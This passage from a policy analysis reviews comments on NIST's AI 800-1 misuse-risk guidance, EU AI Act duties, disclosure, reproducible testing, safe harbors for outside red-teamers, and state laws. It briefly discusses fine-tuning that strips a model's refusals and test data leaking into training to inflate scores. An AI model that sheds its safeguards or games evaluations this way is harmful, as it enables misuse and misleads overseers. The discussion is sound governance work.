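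The center suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models, establish norms for documenting how developers manage misuse risk. Hugging Face had already set norms for the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. The idea is promising because a platform can reach thousands of developers and adapters that will never read a NIST document. If the platform in the example had asked whether the adapter had repeated Heron's safety tests, the adapter might have discovered the problem before anyone built an app.

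The center also wanted developers to consult the people who will use their documentation, because documents written without those readers in mind often leave out what they need. It accepted that distribution channels may have an important role in monitoring for misuse, but wanted the same privacy limits there as for monitoring in general. In the example, the app's developer could look for patterns in anonymous data before a person read any customer's emails, though it would eventually have to identify the account to suspend it.

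The Center for AI Policy also approved of the expanded guidance for the supply chain. Two of its five requests concern the links between companies. It asked NIST to clarify which documentation developers should share beyond their public reports, and to add an appendix with examples of deployment at different levels of access and openness. There is a real gap in the guidance on documentation. Under Practice 7.2, developers share detailed information with downstream deployers and others "as appropriate", so one developer could send its deployers full test results while another sends a summary.

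The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticized the diagram that places the seven objectives around the AI life cycle in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025). The diagram follows a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which stages can overlap and need not come in order. The think tank thought this made it hard to match a measure to its stage. It proposed seven stages instead: data collection, model design, training and evaluation, deployment, application, user interaction, and ongoing maintenance.

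The proposed stages would help with the Heron example because they separate the release of a model from its use in an application and from what people do with the application. Different companies are usually in charge at each stage. But the adapter and the app's developer both work in the same stage, applying the model, so a guide organized by stages would still have to specify which of them tests the refusals.

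The Institute for Security and Technology also asked NIST to add AI agents to its list of challenges, because agents "will blur the lines of liability". When agents act on the results of other agents' decisions, the outcome is less closely tied to what the original deployer intended. In a case of deliberate misuse, the attacker's guilt may still be clear, but it would be less clear how much responsibility each company bears, especially if several agents built by different companies caused the harm. NIST can't decide legal liability, but it could have advised companies to agree in advance on who will shut down which agent.

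The think tank also proposed a new Practice 6.6, "Monitor and refine counter-misuse practices." Developers would study the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed at first and why safeguards failed, then share the lessons across the supply chain. Sharing them would help other companies that use the adapted version of Heron, provided someone told them about the gang. The lessons about missed cases would be the most valuable, but companies would probably be most reluctant to share them.

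The think tank added commercial reasons to follow voluntary guidance, while conceding that they might not belong in a technical document. For example, it expected the U.S. government to favor suppliers with strong security standards. It also cited a report by the consulting firm Bain in which organizations with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work. Well-run companies may be better at both responsible AI and making a profit from AI, so this is weak evidence that following the guidance would raise profits. The prospect of government contracts is a more convincing incentive, but it would matter little to a student who adapts models as a hobby.

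### How the European Union divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act assigns responsibility more clearly. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which took effect in August 2025, place duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a company that modifies a model can also become a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm). The Commission's suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

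The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those who do have duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's law firm summary, *EU Commission* (2025). This test does not apply to the original provider, whose later training always counts as work on the same model.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, when a company builds a model into a product, the original provider keeps the duties that apply to the model, and the company takes on those that apply to AI systems. The original provider can avoid the model duties by explicitly excluding the EU market.

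Suppose training Heron took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the suggested test, the adapter would become a provider if it used more than 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on marketing emails might take 10²¹, a thousandth of that, so Heron's developer would remain the model's only provider. The app's developer would be responsible for the app. Each company could work out its position from a few facts, which it could not do from Section 3 of the second draft.

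The test is clear because it measures computation, but computation is a poor guide to misuse. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take far less than a third of the original computation. Such a change might still qualify under the broader question of whether it is significant, but the Commission has described the threshold as high enough to exclude most fine-tuning. An adapter that weakens a model's safeguards will therefore usually have no duties as a provider, even though the original developer had no part in the change.

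The Act does more than the Institute's guidance to inform companies that build on a model, at least when the model is closed. Under Article 53, a provider must give these companies enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. But models under a free and open-source license are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If Heron had such a license, the app's developer would have no more right to information about it in Europe than in the United States.

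The Act's heavier duties for applications also depend on the use. They apply in areas such as hiring and credit, and would mostly not apply to an app for writing sales emails. App stores and social networks come under a separate European law, the Digital Services Act, which requires them to give people a way to report illegal content. The Institute listed a similar but voluntary measure for distribution platforms.

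## How much developers should disclose and who may test their models

Objective 7 of AI 800-1 covers what a developer should tell regulators, researchers, the public and companies that build on its model. Practice 4.1, on testing a model, and Practice 6.4, on protecting outside researchers, largely determine whether outsiders can check what they are told.

### Disclosure in the first draft

In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute divided Objective 7, "Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk", into three practices.

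Under Practice 7.1, the developer publishes transparency reports and updates them regularly, for example with each major version of a model. The reports describe how the developer tested the model and what it found, which safeguards it uses, where relevant training data came from, and how it decides whether to release a model. The developer may leave out details that would endanger the public or make a safeguard useless.

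Practice 7.2 is "Disclose information about risk management practices to promote accountability." The developer should regularly share at least as much information as is described in the documentation lists for all the other practices. The recipients should be "effectively independent" of the people who develop and deploy the model and have the power to hold the developer to account, for instance by making deficiencies public. The Institute did not say who these recipients might be.

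Under Practice 7.3, the developer reports incidents and hazards to AI incident databases, after deciding for itself which kinds of misuse to report.

Practice 6.4 covers outsiders who test a model without the developer's invitation. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack has to send it the kind of request an attacker would, and may lose the account or be sued as a result. The Institute therefore recommended that developers publish a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. It also suggested that developers consider giving vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

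### Disclosure that could help attackers

SIIA feared that companies would hesitate to release models if Objective 7 exposed them to legal liability. The concern is realistic because anyone who later sues could use a company's report of a weakness as evidence. But a court may order the company to hand over its internal documents anyway, and hiding a known weakness could look worse than disclosing it.

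SIIA also warned that public descriptions of misuse risks could "serve as a roadmap for malicious behavior". It called Practice 7.1 overly broad and quoted the two passages that let developers withhold dangerous details. Quoting them is odd, since they address the problem SIIA described, but SIIA may have meant that they are too vague. The Institute did not say how developers should decide which details are dangerous, and a company could use the same exceptions to hide a result that is embarrassing but not dangerous.

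The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry group, made this argument more precisely. It agreed that experts need transparency to validate a test, but warned that published test questions can end up in later models' training data and inflate their scores. It added that operational details may help attackers get around protections. The Forum suggested publishing some of the prompts and data and withholding the rest.

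Suppose a developer has 1,000 test questions, publishes 200 chosen at random, and its model answers 60% of the full set correctly. An outsider who runs the 200 will usually get a score within about 6 percentage points of 60%. This is enough to expose a developer that reported 40%, but not one that reported 57%. If the developer's next model scores 85% on the published questions and 65% on the 800 unpublished ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. For the most dangerous questions, which nobody should publish, outsiders would still have to trust the developer or send an auditor.

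The first draft already had something similar in its documentation for Practice 4.1, which includes "a representative subset of datasets", but the Institute had not explained why a developer might hold back the rest.

MIRI wanted documents to be public by default. The developer would first assess whether publishing a document could be dangerous, for example by spreading knowledge of how to misuse AI. If so, it would go only to limited parties, such as regulators, auditors, security experts and possibly other developers. MIRI also wanted the guidance to recommend an audience for each document and to be stricter about what each should contain. The documentation for Practice 1.2 was only "an impact assessment" for each threat profile, and MIRI asked the Institute to specify that it should cover everything in that practice's recommendations.

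MIRI's rule accounts for SIIA's concern about attackers without making secrecy the default. Its weakness is that MIRI did not say who should judge whether a document is dangerous. A developer that judges its own documents has commercial reasons to find them dangerous.

As a partial remedy, Schuett and colleagues proposed that developers publish a policy stating what they will share, with whom, and what they will not share. Without such a policy, a reader who finds no biology results in a report can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or is withholding the score. They also wanted transparency reports to describe where people use a model, for which tasks, and how that use is changing.

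CDT and Data & Society asked for more transparency about how developers calculate how much risk they will tolerate. SIIA's members would probably have found this the hardest information to publish, because a jury could see from it what harm the company was prepared to accept.

### Reports to the government and near misses

Some information is too sensitive to publish but useful to a government. Schuett and colleagues gave the example of a model that would make criminals much better at hacking. If the developer warned the government before the release, officials could put more resources into cybersecurity. Schuett and colleagues suggested that reports to the government include the estimated misuse risk and actions the government could take.

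At a minimum, they expected developers to follow the reporting rules in Biden's executive order, which included sharing red-team results. President Trump rescinded the order four months later, ending those rules.

Schuett and colleagues also wanted incident reports to cover near misses, events in which a system could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. As an invented example, suppose one kind of misuse causes serious harm once every two years, with 30 near misses for each case. In six months, a developer would expect 0.25 serious cases and 7.5 near misses. If the danger doubled, those figures would rise to 0.5 and 15. Nobody could detect the change in serious cases, but a careful developer would probably notice the extra near misses.

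It is hard to decide what counts as an incident. A model that refuses a request for weapons advice may have stopped a terrorist or a curious teenager, and people would learn little from a database full of curious teenagers' requests. Schuett and colleagues asked developers to separate safety incidents from security incidents, because the two usually call for different treatment, but did not define what should count.

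According to ITIF's summary, the Center for Data Innovation asked for "an incident reporting mechanism" to track misuse after deployment. Since Practice 7.3 already covered reports to existing databases, the center presumably wanted something more formal. Stanford HAI was more specific and asked the Institute to endorse adverse event reporting, which regulators already use for harm from medicines. A federal advisory committee had recommended piloting such a system for AI in November 2023. A regulator that receives reports from every developer can notice an attacker who moves between companies' models, which no single developer would see.

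### Tests that outsiders can repeat

Under Practice 4.1 of the first draft, a developer's documentation would include a description of each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it". Stanford HAI supported the aim but thought developers would interpret the phrase in different ways and leave out important details. It asked the Institute to list the essentials: how the developer collected and prepared the data, the prompts, the settings used to run the model, and any second model used to grade the answers.

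The Stanford researchers also thought that a description alone would often not be enough. They reported that only three of 14 major developers ran externally reproducible evaluations for intentional harm. The figure comes from the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose lead author, Rishi Bommasani, also signed the comment. It doesn't cover developers' current practice, but it shows that common practice was far from the draft's standard when the Institute wrote the draft.

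They therefore wanted developers to release the evaluation code, data and evaluator models where possible. A company with trade secrets in its code could release only the part that turns test questions into prompts. Developers would also publicly report how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, instead of just trying to avoid overlap. The same standard would apply to capability forecasts, red-teaming and tests of safeguards.

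Publishing these materials also lets others improve the tests. Stanford HAI cited researchers who found that some narrow categories were overrepresented in existing sets of harmful requests and proposed a more detailed scheme with 45 categories.

But reproducing a test only checks results for the risks the developer chose to test. If a developer tests its model's knowledge of chemistry and ignores fraud, outsiders who repeat the chemistry test will learn nothing about fraud. The Stanford researchers made the same distinction and concluded that third parties must also be free to decide what to test.

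### Protection for outside researchers

In a June 2024 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre explained that companies prohibited outside researchers from testing whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could be tricked into threatening national security. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have more protection, including companies' safe harbors and a Justice Department policy.

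Stanford HAI welcomed Practice 6.4 for this reason, and so did Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which praised the draft's emphasis on researcher access. Stanford HAI warned that social media companies' terms of service had made research on their platforms less effective, and that security researchers had faced legal threats for work done in good faith. It wanted each safe harbor to specify:

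- what information a researcher must provide to show good faith;
- which terms of service don't apply to such research;
- how far in advance a researcher must tell the company before publishing;
- how a researcher can appeal against a suspension, and what reasons the company must give for one.

These details matter because a vague promise protects only researchers willing to risk the company interpreting it against them. Clear criteria also help the company reject false claims from attackers who say they are researchers when caught.

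RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) calls for more specific recommendations on bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The Institute covered these programs in Practice 6.5.

### Who gained from the second draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute made disclosure more detailed in some places and less demanding in others.

| Part of the second draft | What changed | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
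| Documentation in general | May be for "internal record-keeping"; sensitive details may go only to national security authorities | Developers, and to some extent the government |
| Practice 4.1 | Lists what an outsider needs to reproduce a test; adds the test results | Outside researchers |
| Practice 4.2 | Independence is one factor among several in choosing a red team; the documentation omits the team's strategies | Developers |
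| Practice 6.4 | Lists the safe harbor and flaw-reporting policies as documentation | Outside researchers, slightly |
| Practice 6.5 | Suggests following the norms of existing bounty programs | Outside researchers, slightly |
| Practice 7.1 | Adds results from tests after release and plans for safety improvements | The public |
| Practice 7.2 | Drops accountability from the title, and the advice on independent recipients | Developers |
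| Practice 7.3 | Drops "hazards" from the title; adds other developers as recipients of reports | Other developers |

The change to Practice 4.1 is the clearest match between a comment and the new text. Stanford HAI had listed "data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters, evaluator models, etc." The Institute's new example has the same five items in the same order. NIST did not say where the list came from, but coincidence seems unlikely. The Institute did not add Stanford's other requests on testing, such as releasing code or publicly reporting overlap with the training data. It also left the safe harbor almost unchanged, adding neither an appeals process nor criteria for good faith.

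Practice 7.2 changed more. Its title is now just "Disclose information about risk management practices", and its purpose is "to advance the science of AI safety". The recipients are other developers, downstream deployers and other entities in the supply chain, "as appropriate". Auditors could still be among them, because the Institute counts auditors as part of the supply chain, and the summary of Objective 7 still mentions accountability. But a developer could follow the new practice by sharing its methods only with companies that have no reason to criticize it.

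The Institute also added a document to Practice 6.3, on reporting misuse. The document, which the Institute marked "for internal use", summarizes possible deficiencies in the company's risk management and errors in its disclosures. Under the first draft, independent recipients were supposed to be able to make such deficiencies public. The new document has some merit, since employees may write more honestly if they know that outsiders won't read it, but it would have worked better alongside the old Practice 7.2 than in place of it.

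Developers worried about lawsuits gained most from these changes, although SIIA had not specifically asked for any of them. Dropping the red team's strategies from the documentation also fits the concern that disclosure would help attackers. But the new "high-level summary" makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the team tried hard enough.

The second draft adopted little of what MIRI and Schuett and colleagues requested. The Institute did not make publication the default, and its example of a restricted audience, national security authorities, is narrower than MIRI's list. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to report to the government as well as the public, but the second draft allows them to give details to the government instead of the public. Practice 7.3 does not include near misses. The title no longer mentions "hazards", but the first draft's recommendations already covered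 only verified misuse.

None of these changes appears among the five key updates that NIST announced.

### Requests in the second round

The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the Institute to restore some of the emphasis on independence. It accepted that developers might need their own experts for sensitive work, but did not want developers to rely only on people with a stake in the result. It wanted independent experts to help write threat profiles, design tests and serve on red teams, and independent evaluators to get access to a model before its release. A safe harbor alone can't provide that early access.

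The center also wanted the Institute to explain the purpose of each document it recommended. A record for a company's own engineers should differ from one for the public, and a developer that doesn't know the purpose may produce something too vague for either audience.

The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to encourage companies to promise explicitly not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. Practice 6.3 already recommends policies that "protect and reward" people who report problems. The center also wanted companies to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. If someone steals a model's weights, the theft may be the only warning, because the thief can misuse the model in private.

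### Voluntary measures since the second draft

NIST has since released draft guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation, open for comment until September 16, 2026, and plans to submit the final draft to a standards organization, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The templates could give developers some of the detail that the Center for Democracy & Technology found missing from AI 800-1. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, so commenters' influence will be even harder to trace than it is for AI 800-1.

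In January 2026, the security company HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbor for outside researchers who study AI systems. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorized, take no legal action against it, and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They also agree to support researchers if third parties sue. The safe harbor goes beyond Practice 6.4 in some respects, but adoption is voluntary, and it covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

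### State laws on frameworks, incidents and audits

California, New York and Illinois have since made some of this disclosure compulsory. The main requirements of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved.

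The company may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This resembles MIRI's default of publishing first and restricting only what is dangerous, but MIRI did not propose an exception for trade secrets. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

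Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports go to the government, as Schuett and colleagues wanted, and are exempt from public records requests.

But the law's definition of an incident is narrow. For misuse, it mostly covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would probably not have qualified. Practice 7.3 lets developers choose their own categories, so they could report far more than the law requires, or almost nothing.

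SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation for reporting a danger if they are responsible for managing the most serious risks, which partly matches the Center for AI Policy's request. The law has no safe harbor for outside researchers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of identifying it, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million.

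Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor resembles the independent recipient that the Institute described in its first draft and dropped from the second. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see and publish. A company whose framework was too weak could pass an audit that only checked whether it had followed that framework.
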